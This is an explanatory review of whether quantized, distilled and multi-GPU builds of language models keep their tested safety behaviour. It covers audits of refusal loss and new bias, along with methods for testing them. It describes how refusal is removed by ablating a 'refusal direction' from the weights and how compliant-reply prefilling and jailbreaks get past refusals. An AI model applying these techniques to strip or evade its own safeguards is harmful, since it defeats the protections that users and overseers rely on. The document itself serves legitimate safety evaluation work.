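# Whether a compressed AI model run across many GPUs or CPUs keeps its tested safety behaviour, and how to check

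## What compression and multi-processor execution change in a tested model

Companies that build large language models test them for safety before release by recording their replies to harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that invite biased answers. But users mostly get a different version. To save memory and money, the developer or someone else stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, sometimes trains a smaller model to imitate it, and spreads the computation over several processors. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the usual chat model on phones and laptops as a 4-bit copy that a third party may have made with a single command. People check that the copy is still capable but assume that it still refuses harmful requests.

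The *original* is the version on which the developer ran its safety tests, and it usually stores each number in 16 bits. A *build* is a specific version made from the original, such as a particular 4-bit file. *Safety behaviour* is how a model responds to requests where harm is possible, that is, whether it refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids biased answers.

### From weights to words

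A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with the simplest case, multiplying an input of 2.0 by a weight of 0.5 to get an output of 1.0. Real models do billions of these multiplications, arranged in layers. Each layer adds up many of the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its final output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Always picking the top-scoring token is called greedy decoding. The model generates refusals in the same way as any other reply, so anything that changes the scores can in principle change its safety behaviour.

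A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion weights, takes up 159.4 GB. Rose says nobody considers it a big model.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that each can be stored in fewer bits. For example, four weights might be 0.70, -0.33, 0.12 and 0.02. Four bits can encode sixteen whole numbers, such as -8 to 7, and a scale of 0.1 puts the largest weight at 7. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores these codes with the scale. To use the weights, it multiplies each code by the scale.

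| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| -0.33 | -3.3 | -3 | -0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | -0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | -0.02 |

The effect of the errors depends on the input. If all four inputs are 1, the weighted sum goes from 0.51 to 0.50, because the errors nearly cancel. If the second input is -2 instead, the sum goes from 1.50 to 1.40. So the same compressed model can match the original almost exactly on one kind of text and differ noticeably on another.

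The scale matters as much as the number of bits. If the group had also contained a weight of 2.1, the scale would have had to be 0.3, and both 0.12 and 0.02 would have been rounded to zero. Practical formats therefore give each small block of weights its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that one more bit cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter.

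The simplest method, round-to-nearest, is the procedure in the table and needs no data. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that needs sample text, called calibration data. The method runs this text through the model and rounds the weights in a way meant to keep each layer's output close to what it was. The goal is to make ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the layer's weights, Ŵ is their rounded versions and X is the layer's inputs on the sample text. GPTQ rounds the weights in a fixed order and, after each step, adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. In the example, after rounding -0.33 to -0.30, GPTQ might lower 0.12 and 0.02 slightly before rounding them. The size of these adjustments depends on the calibration data, so two people with different sample text can make different 4-bit files from the same original.

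AWQ also uses calibration data, but only to identify the most important weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, found that protecting about 1% of the weights removes most of the damage, and that these weights can be found by looking for large activations, not large weights. The method multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. For example, a weight of -0.33 that had a rounding error of 0.03 can be doubled to -0.66, which rounds to -0.70. Halving that gives -0.35, which reduces the error to 0.02. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, at 3 bits, and measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts reference text (lower is better). Plain rounding gave 23.54, doubling the important weights gave 11.92, and the 16-bit model had 10.86. A factor of 4 did slightly worse than a factor of 2 because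 it stretched the scale for all the other weights in the block.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on CPUs as well as GPUs. Its older 4-bit type, Q4_0, gives every 32 weights one scale. The newer "K" types use super-blocks of 256 weights, divided into smaller groups whose scales are often rounded too, and they keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt puts the popular Q4_K_M type at roughly 4.5 bits per weight, while the files Kaya made from two small models came to 5.00. "The 4-bit version" of a model can therefore refer to different files, and a safety result for one does not automatically apply to another.

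The original model is not always a 16-bit one, either. The larger version of the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights, and the last stage of its training included rounding most of them to 4 bits, so that training can adapt the weights to the rounding. A safety test of the rounded model already covers the rounding's effects.

### Pruning, distillation and the KV cache

Pruning deletes weights, either by setting single weights to zero or, in its structured form, by removing whole channels or layers. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The textbook chapter *Model Optimizations* groups distillation with pruning as a way to reduce redundancy, but Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) separate it from compression in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*: "It does not compress the existing model. It replaces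 it." That distinction seems right for safety purposes too. Every weight in a quantized file has a counterpart in the original, so one can compute the difference. Because a student's weights have no such counterparts, whatever safety behaviour it has must have come through its training.

To write each token, a model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens. As the model runs, the software adds these to the KV cache instead of computing them again. Singh and colleagues give the cache's size as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × conversations × bytes per number. For a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, that makes 128 KiB per token at 16 bits per number, or about 13 GB for a single conversation of 100,000 tokens. Operators therefore have a reason to round the cache as well as the weights. Rounding the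 cache doesn't change the weight file, so inspecting that file wouldn't reveal it.

### Splitting the work over processors

Large models do not fit in one processor's memory. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take 350 GB at 16 bits each, while Nvidia's B200 GPU has 192 GB of memory. A model can still be too large after compression, since 1.6 trillion weights would take 800 GB even at 4 bits each.

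Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. In the example above, one GPU could hold the restored weights 0.70 and -0.30 and another 0.10 and 0.00. With all inputs at 1, the GPUs compute 0.40 and 0.10, and a communication step adds these to get 0.50. In *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, Mirzaei and Mitra (2026) counted two such steps per layer for each generated token and found that communication can take 30–40% of generation time.

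Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a consecutive run of whole layers. Only the activations pass from one stage to the next, and some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains that the experts sit on different devices, and that the system sends each token to the devices that hold its experts and then combines the results. Large operators mix these methods. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's serving engine, which uses all of them and also runs full copies of the model side by side.

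Computers add numbers with limited precision, so a different order of addition can change the last digits of a score, even though it would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Singh and colleagues point out that the compiler, which turns the model into code for a particular chip, can also reorder additions, and that this can amplify or dampen quantization error.

The choices also constrain one another. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) reports on an 8-bit Qwen model running on four older Nvidia GPUs. Tensor parallelism alone would have split each expert's 640 columns into pieces of 160, which the available 8-bit code for those GPUs could not handle with weight blocks 128 wide. The team switched to expert parallelism and patched one line of the serving software. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a harder move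 to AMD chips without native 4-bit arithmetic, where the software has to unpack the 4-bit weights while the model runs. In both cases the operators started from a published weight file but ran the model with code that was partly their own.

### Measuring refusal

A tester needs a fixed set of prompts and a way to label the replies. HEx-PHI, for instance, contains 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. A model that declines everything would score 100%, so testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. XSTest has 250 safe prompts for this purpose.

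The labels come from a judge, either a person or a second model. Searching for stock phrases takes less work. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A reply that apologises and then gives the instructions would count as a refusal, so they also had a second model check each reply for harmful content. Model judges make mistakes too. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge marked 21.1% of a model's replies as harmful, while human labellers marked 38.3%. Much of the gap involved replies that the length limit cut off just as the model began to comply.

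A tester compares two builds by giving both the same prompts. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful prompts, 6 go from refusal to compliance and 5 go the other way. The refusal rate has dropped by one percentage point (the *paired shift*), but 11% of the labels have changed (the *churn*). Comparing only the refusal rates would miss nearly all of these changes.

### Why refusal might be fragile

Two findings about how models refuse give some reason for worry. The first concerns the opening words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI prompts. The same model before any safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When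 they instead forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

If a reply depends so heavily on its first tokens, a small error there could have a large effect. For example, if the token that opens a refusal scores 5.1 and "Sure" scores 5.0, an error of 0.2 in either score can swap their order, and the rest of the reply will tend to follow from whichever token comes first. The same error has no effect when the gap is wide. Training also affects how much refusal depends on the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

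The other finding concerns activations, the numbers a layer produces for each token. One token's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, Arditi and colleagues averaged these points over harmful prompts and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in that space. When they removed the activations' component along this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga can be dangerous. The removal can be made permanent by editing the weights, and it has little effect on other abilities, so an ordinary quality test could easily miss it.

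In later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal. The directions were clearly distinct, but pushing a model along any of them raised refusal and over-refusal in much the same way. *Minionese* (2026) summarises further studies, including one that separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction.

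The two findings make it plausible that quantization damages refusal, but they don't show that it does. Arditi and colleagues targeted the one direction that matters for refusal, while rounding error is untargeted and most of it could fall elsewhere. Only tests of actual builds can show whether the damage happens, and Kaya notes that audits so far disagree even about whether 4-bit builds refuse less or more.

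### Three separate questions

Someone who relies on the original's safety tests has to ask three things about the model that is actually running.

- **Does the build behave like the original?** This is a matter of running both on the same prompts. A file made with perfect care from the right original can still refuse less.
- **Was the build made from the original?** This is about where the file came from. A file of unknown origin could match the original on every test prompt and differ on prompts that nobody tried.
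- **Does the serving stack compute the build correctly?** The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a request and its reply. A good file can give bad answers if the code that unpacks its weights or adds up partial results has a fault.

Execution is *controlled* if the operator has recorded and fixed everything that determines the output: the weight file, the quantization method and its calibration data, the precision of the KV cache, the software versions, the split over processors, the rule for picking tokens, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With Arditi and colleagues' edit, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests with its default system prompt and to 62.9% without it. Execution is *validated* if there is evidence that the tested behaviours hold in the configuration that runs. An operator who faithfully records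 and fixes a build that nobody has tested for refusals has control but not validation. Validation tends not to last without control, because the next software update may change the configuration that the evidence covers.

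## An audit of 51 quantized builds, comparing quality scores with refusal rates

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether quality scores could replace refusal tests for 51 quantized builds of six small open models. In nine builds, quality stayed level or rose while refusals dropped sharply, so a 4-bit build that scores well on quality tests still needs refusal tests.

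### What the audit measured

The six models come from four families: Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B, meaning one and three billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Kadadekar tested up to seven GGUF levels of each, from 16 bits down to Q2_K at roughly 2.5 bits per weight, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. The baseline was the 16-bit version where possible, but for the two 7B models it was the 8-bit Q8_0 file, so the audit can't measure what those models lost between 16 and 8 bits. Excluding the six baselines leaves 45 builds to compare.

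Each build answered 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and coding tasks. The main quality score, BERTScore, uses another language model to measure how closely a reply matches a reference text in meaning. The other 468 prompts tested safety: 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get around a refusal), 50 questions about common misconceptions and 198 about social bias. The refusal rate covers the plainly harmful requests and the jailbreaks. All builds used greedy decoding.

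Kadadekar calls a build *hidden-danger* if its BERTScore is at most 2 points below the baseline while its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. A *near-hidden-danger* build may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine builds met the first definition and one met the second. The table shows eight of these ten and two other builds for comparison. It has two refusal columns because Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer report from Kadadekar's research project, measures refusals in two ways, by counting stock refusal phrases and by using labels from a model judge, Gemma 3 12B.

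| Build | BERTScore change | Refusal change, phrase count | Refusal change, judge | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ | +8.49 | -68.18 | -44.3 | hidden |
| Llama-3.2-1B AWQ | +8.27 | -61.82 | -37.4 | hidden |
| Phi-2 GPTQ | +3.21 | -55.45 | -28.1 | hidden |
| Llama-3.2-3B AWQ | -0.83 | -22.73 | -22.7 | hidden |
| Llama-3.2-3B GPTQ | 0.00 | -20.91 | -21.8 | hidden |
| Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S | +0.98 | -13.64 | -3.6 | hidden |
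| Qwen2.5-7B Q2_K | +2.39 | -12.27 | -3.6 | hidden |
| Mistral-7B Q2_K | -2.12 | -11.36 | -8.4 | near |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B GPTQ | -12.98 | -47.73 | -29.5 | neither |
| Llama-3.2-3B Q4_K_M | -0.89 | -10.00 | 0.0 | not listed |

The other two hidden-danger builds are the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Mistral-7B, whose refusal rates fell by 15.91 and 12.27 percentage points. In total, seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden-danger builds, compared with two of the 34 GGUF builds. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused much less often, but its quality fell so far that an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

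At Q5_K_M, none of the six models moved by more than 3.2 points on the phrase count or 2.73 by the judge's labels, and the largest phrase-count change was an increase in refusals. Kadadekar treats this level as the lowest that showed no serious problem, but still wants each model reviewed. At Q4_K_M, Llama-3.2-3B lost exactly 10 points on the phrase count, while its quality barely changed. This meets Kadadekar's rule as worded, but the build isn't on the list. The judge found no loss in this build, so the omission probably does no harm, but it shows that the result can depend heavily on how refusals are counted.

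### Phrase counts against a judge

The published list uses the phrase count. *Technical Report 134 v3* (Banterhearts, 2026) says this count looks for about 15 patterns and misses contractions such as "I can't". Mistral's baseline refused 23.6% of harmful prompts by the phrase count and 91.3% according to the judge. For Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, the phrase count fell by 56.8 points, while the judge's figure fell only from 100% to 97.7%. Either the build was still refusing in unusual words or the judge mistook garbled text for refusals.

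The three GGUF builds on the list all lost fewer than 10 points by the judge's labels. The two Mistral builds are also doubtful, because the phrase count misses most of that model's refusals. Banterhearts also estimates that a test of this size reliably detects only changes of about 18 points or more, and both Mistral builds fell by less than that. The remaining five builds lost over 20 points by both counts: the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two Llama models, and Phi-2 GPTQ.

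Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten listed builds changed category. But Gemma's own labels already put three of the ten under the 10-point threshold, so the categories seem to be based on the phrase count, which a new judge cannot change. The relabeling therefore gives the categories only limited support. No person checked the labels.

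Still, five builds are enough to show that good quality scores don't justify skipping the refusal test. Even one build with good quality scores and collapsed refusals would show this, however rare such builds are. This can happen because the quality score is averaged over summaries and coding tasks, which contain no harmful requests. Skipping the test also saves little compute. Kadadekar's safety runs and the first judge's labels took about 50 GPU-hours for all 51 builds, or roughly one hour per build.

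### Why pooled correlations mislead

The relationship between quality and refusal differed from model to model. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from -1 to +1, where +1 means that they move in perfect step. Banterhearts found a correlation of +0.94 between BERTScore and refusal across the builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so for that model a drop in quality was a warning that refusals had fallen too. For Phi-2 the correlation was -0.69, so refusals tended to be lower where quality was higher. Pooling all the models gave about +0.12, which looks like no relationship and describes neither model. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, when a relationship changes or disappears as groups are merged.

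Kadadekar repeated the comparison for 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, at least one model had a positive correlation and at least one had a negative correlation. The paper presents this as a structural difference between models, but chance could produce nearly the same result. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would have the same sign only 1 time in 32. Both signs would then appear in about 35 of the 36 pairs on average.

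The individual correlations are also unreliable, since each rests on only five to eight builds. Removing the GPTQ build weakens Phi-2's correlation from -0.69 to about -0.23. The data therefore don't establish that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models, but they do show that a pooled correlation is no basis for approving a particular build. Kadadekar relies mainly on the hidden-danger builds for the same reason.

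### Looking for a cheaper warning sign

Measurements taken inside the model might identify bad builds that quality scores miss. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on the six 16-bit models and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds.

- **Uncertainty about the first token.** Since refusals depend so much on their opening words, one would expect this to change in the bad builds. It did not separate them from the others.
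- **The refusal direction.** This is the direction in activation space that Arditi and colleagues removed to stop models refusing. Its cosine similarity to the 16-bit version, where 1 means an identical direction, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
- **Confidence.** Shifts in how confident the model was in its answers had almost no connection with the damage.
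- **Error in safety-related neurons.** Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was equally true of good and bad builds.

With so few builds, these probes could have missed a moderate effect. The second probe measures only where the direction points, so it could miss a build that keeps the direction but whose activations move less far along it in response to a harmful prompt. Kadadekar leaves measuring that movement to later work.

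A screen based on the wording of refusals, the Refusal Template Stability Index, did work. It combines four changes from the baseline: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly refusals are spread over those openings, and the average length of a refusal. Kadadekar scales each change to between 0 and 1, weights it by how strongly it correlated with refusal loss, and adds them up. Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening had dropped by 33.5 percentage points, and its refusals had become 68 tokens longer on average.

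With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged 22 of the 45 builds for safety testing, including all ten on the danger list. It did equally well when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and recomputed the weights from the other 44. But Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same data, and the rate of distinct openings caught nine of the ten on its own. Part of the success may also arise because the screen and the refusal measure both depend on stock phrases. A model that drops those phrases will get a high score on the screen and a low phrase count even if it still refuses. The screen also needs the model's replies to harmful prompts, and collecting those is most of the work of a refusal test.

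### Was it the rounding?

Banterhearts concludes that AWQ and GPTQ destroy safety behaviour that GGUF builds of similar size preserve. This is a much stronger claim than the one about quality scores, but every comparison between an AWQ or GPTQ build and its baseline changes the software as well as the weights. The baselines and all the GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) had already listed differences between serving programs as a separate safety problem, which it called "backend-driven template divergence".

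The quality scores give some reason to suspect the software. It would be odd for rounding to improve a model's BERTScore by more than 8 points. The quality scores come from a separate set of prompts, so the gain can't have the cause Banterhearts gives, which is that the model now writes long, fluent answers to harmful requests where it used to give short refusals. AWQ and GPTQ also round weights in quite different ways, yet their quality changes nearly match: +8.27 and +8.49 for Llama-3.2-1B, and -13.67 and -12.98 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A shared cause, such as a difference in how the two programs format prompts or end replies, would explain this, and so might some effect common to all 4-bit rounding. Running the 16-bit models through the same quality and refusal tests in Transformers would settle much of the question.

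Some of the conversions may also have been faulty. Kadadekar made the AWQ and GPTQ files with default settings, and the AWQ conversion of Phi-2 failed outright. The model card for the GPTQ version, *Self-Quantized Phi-2 (GPTQ 4-bit) for Quality-Safety Correlation Research* (Kadadekar, 2026), lists a script for checking the finished files and a 766-line log of what went wrong. Such a check can show that a file loads and produces text, but it could miss subtler faults.

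Quality scores still can't replace refusal tests. Even if a bad conversion or a mismatched prompt format caused the collapse, the broken build passed a quality check that should have caught it. The audit can't support a general ranking of AWQ and GPTQ below GGUF. It also can't show that rounding does more harm than random noise of the same size, which Kaya tested separately. It included no models above about 7B parameters, so it provides little evidence about large commercial systems.

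### Do some methods keep a model safer?

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared quantization methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They collected 1,067 questions a model would be likely to refuse, and a judge labelled the replies. Five linguists also rated replies from several versions of the Llama model, and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time. Besides AWQ, the 4-bit methods included QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, and QuIP#, which rounds weights in groups. The table gives the percentage of replies the judge labelled safe.

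| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.50 | 83.13 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.25 | 76.38 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.44 | 79.48 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A later version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and six methods, and again no method is consistently the safest. *Q-resafe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair quantized models, reports that every method it tested lowered safety, whereas in the audit QUIK left Llama's score roughly unchanged.

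These two models lost 3.6 and 1.7 points after AWQ quantization. In Kadadekar's audit, Llama-3.2-1B lost about 62 points by one count and 37 by the other. The models and prompts differ, but the gap makes it harder to believe that AWQ itself caused the larger drop.

Kharinaev and colleagues also show that a safety test can miss a drop in safe replies. They included a Llama model whose refusals had been removed with Arditi and colleagues' method. Its share of safe replies fell to 63.26%, but it averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original model. It could still recognise the safe answer on a test, but this didn't make it refuse.

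### Newly biased answers

Refusal is only one kind of safety behaviour. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested another, avoiding bias, in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, each at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. It used 12,148 questions that the accompanying text does not answer. For example, a text might mention a rich man and a poor man near a shop, and the question might ask which of them stole something. The right answer is always that you can't tell. Each build answered every question five times with some randomness, giving 911,100 records.

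Rath and Maliakkal took the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer, then counted those on which the quantized model chose it at least once in five tries. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text.

| Model | Newly biased at 4 bits | Perplexity change at 4 bits | Newly biased at 3 bits | Perplexity change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | +4.0% | 6.0% | +27.5% |
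| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | +2.8% | 17.7% | +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | +10.5% | 21.1% | +83.3% |

The count includes only questions that became biased, so it doesn't show the net effect. On questions where the 16-bit model had always given the stereotyped answer, the 3-bit builds gave it less often. Overall, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% between 16 and 3 bits, and the share of "can't tell" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Random sampling must also account for some of the newly biased questions, and a second run of the 16-bit models would have shown how many. The number is probably small, because the 8-bit builds, which are very close to the originals, had fewer than 1%.

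Rath and Maliakkal's table shows perplexity rising by up to 10.5% at 4 bits, though they write that it rose by under 3% in all three models. They also describe these changes as invisible to perplexity, but Phi's rose by 83% at 3 bits. The comparison between models is better evidence that perplexity can miss new bias. Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits and the most newly biased answers. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by much less than Qwen's, but its share of newly biased answers was about three times as large.

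## Testing whether 4-bit rounding does more than random noise

Rounding a model to 4 bits adds a small error to almost every weight. Refusal might be so fragile that any errors of that size would disturb it, whatever the rounding method. Kaya tested this by giving small chat models artificial errors of the same size as the real ones. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the effects of artificial and real errors on general performance. Artificial errors hurt the BLOOM models about as much as real 8-bit rounding did, and hurt the LLaMA models considerably more.

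Anyone who changes a model's weights could reuse Kaya's design, so this section describes it in detail. The design also takes little compute. Building the models, generating the replies and judging them took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory.

### The two tests

Kaya compared 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with 4-bit builds from mlx-lm, a program that runs models on Apple chips. By default, mlx-lm rounds weights to the nearest 4-bit value, with one scale for every 64 weights. The main tests used greedy decoding and stopped each reply at 128 tokens.

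One test used 562 harmful requests. Kaya began the model's answer with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, using the same opening for every build of a model. Refusal depends so much on the first few tokens that damage should be easiest to see in this test. This method isn't a realistic attack on a model that someone runs at home, because that person could edit the refusals out of the weights instead.

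The other test used jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. Kaya explored 200 of these prompts first, then checked the findings on 400 new ones. On the first 200, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original, but on the new prompts the difference was 3.8 points and not significant after a correction for running several tests.

Kaya also pre-registered the study, writing down the main tests and decision rules before seeing the data they apply to. The plan is in a private code repository with dated entries, not a public registry, so readers who want to check the dates have to ask for the history.

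### Changed labels and changed rates

Before testing the 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how often the judge's labels change without any important change to the model. Rerunning the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts reproduced every reply exactly. An 8-bit build served as the control because it predicts text almost as well as the original. Most of its replies still differed somewhere from the original's, and the judge's label changed on 3–10% of prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 of the 562 labels changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out, with a net increase of only 4 harmful replies.

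Kaya's explanation is that many replies with a fixed opening are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny error can change an early token and tip the rest of the reply either way. The table gives the churn with a fixed opening and the paired shifts in percentage points, where a positive number means more compliance.

| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift, fixed opening | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift, fixed opening | 4-bit shift, jailbreaks |
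|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 | -2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | -1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | -10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | -1.2 | 8.0% | -1.6 | +3.8 |

Llama-3.2-3B shows why churn alone is a poor alarm. With a fixed opening, 4-bit rounding changed 104 of its labels, 52 in each direction.

To decide whether a shift is real, Kaya used the exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts whose label differed between the two builds. If rounding had no effect on the rate, each of these prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. In the jailbreak test, Llama-3.2-3B's label changed on 67 prompts. Only the original complied on 54 of them, and only the 4-bit build complied on the other 13. Sixty-seven fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven less than once in a million tries.

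*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of this test for accuracy. Its results also show that a larger share of changed scores does not necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. An 8-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B changed 8.7% of the scores with no loss of accuracy, while an 8-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B changed only 4.2% but lost a statistically significant 0.6 points. Rerunning the original 8B model, or moving it to different hardware, changed 1.3–2.8% of the scores.

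There is a case for taking churn more seriously. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied models that pick one option from a fixed list, where every changed answer is a changed business decision. A 4-bit build of the larger model had a net loss of six correct answers out of 31,275 questions, but 436 individual answers had got worse. An overall refusal rate is different, because equal changes in both directions leave it unchanged. But if a developer has a short list of requests that the model must never fulfil, even one change from refusing to complying on that list matters, however many other prompts improve.

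### When "no significant difference" is not enough

A test with too few prompts will usually miss even a large difference, so showing that two builds behave alike takes a separate test with a margin chosen in advance. Kaya set the margin at 5 points and counted two builds as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lay entirely between -5 and +5. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build passed with a fixed opening, with an interval from -3.0 to +3.0.

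Developers rarely state in advance how much general quality a compressed model can lose and still count as equivalent to its original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

A margin in percentage points can be far too wide when harmful replies are rare. Kaya also ran the 562 harmful requests with no fixed opening, which is closest to an ordinary refusal test. The original Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them and its 4-bit build to 4.3%. The 95% interval for the increase is 1.2 to 4.3 points, so the build would pass as equivalent within 5 points even though its harmful replies almost tripled. For a model that rarely complies, a margin of one point or a limit on the ratio of the two rates would be better.

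### Opposite shifts in two models

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the new jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. At 8 bits, its compliance rate stayed within 1.3 points of the 16-bit rate. The drop at 4 bits also appeared when Kaya allowed replies three times as long, and on a different set of harmful prompts.

Rounding seems to have made the model warier of jailbreak-like wording, whether or not the request was harmful, so this result probably isn't an improvement in safety. The 4-bit build also refused more of the harmless requests that Kaya had taken from a set written in the style of jailbreaks, 15.2% against 9.5%. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. Kaya hadn't registered the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style requests, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

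Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. With a fixed opening, it continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to the judge. By Kaya's own labels, the shift was much larger, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4).

For these human labels, Kaya read 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build had written each reply. They included every pair where the judge had labelled the two replies differently. For each model, Kaya also drew 25 pairs where the judge had labelled both replies harmful and 25 where it had labelled both harmless, then weighted them to represent all 562 prompts.

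The weighting explains why the human estimate is so uncertain. Among Qwen2.5-3B's 101 pairs with different judge labels, Kaya found harm only in the 4-bit reply 34 times and only in the 16-bit reply 9 times, which accounts for 4.4 points of the shift. The other 15 points come from the 50 sampled pairs in which the judge had labelled both replies the same. Each pair from the "both harmless" group stands for almost 16 prompts, so relabelling one reply can move the estimate by 2.8 points. Kaya planned to label 100 more pairs of this kind if the judge and the human labels agreed too little. This happened for two of the three models, but Kaya didn't label the extra pairs.

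The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. The judge, the human labels and a second judge, Llama Guard 3, all showed more harm in the 4-bit build. Kaya was the only human labeller, so a second would still have helped.

### Replacing the rounding error with other errors

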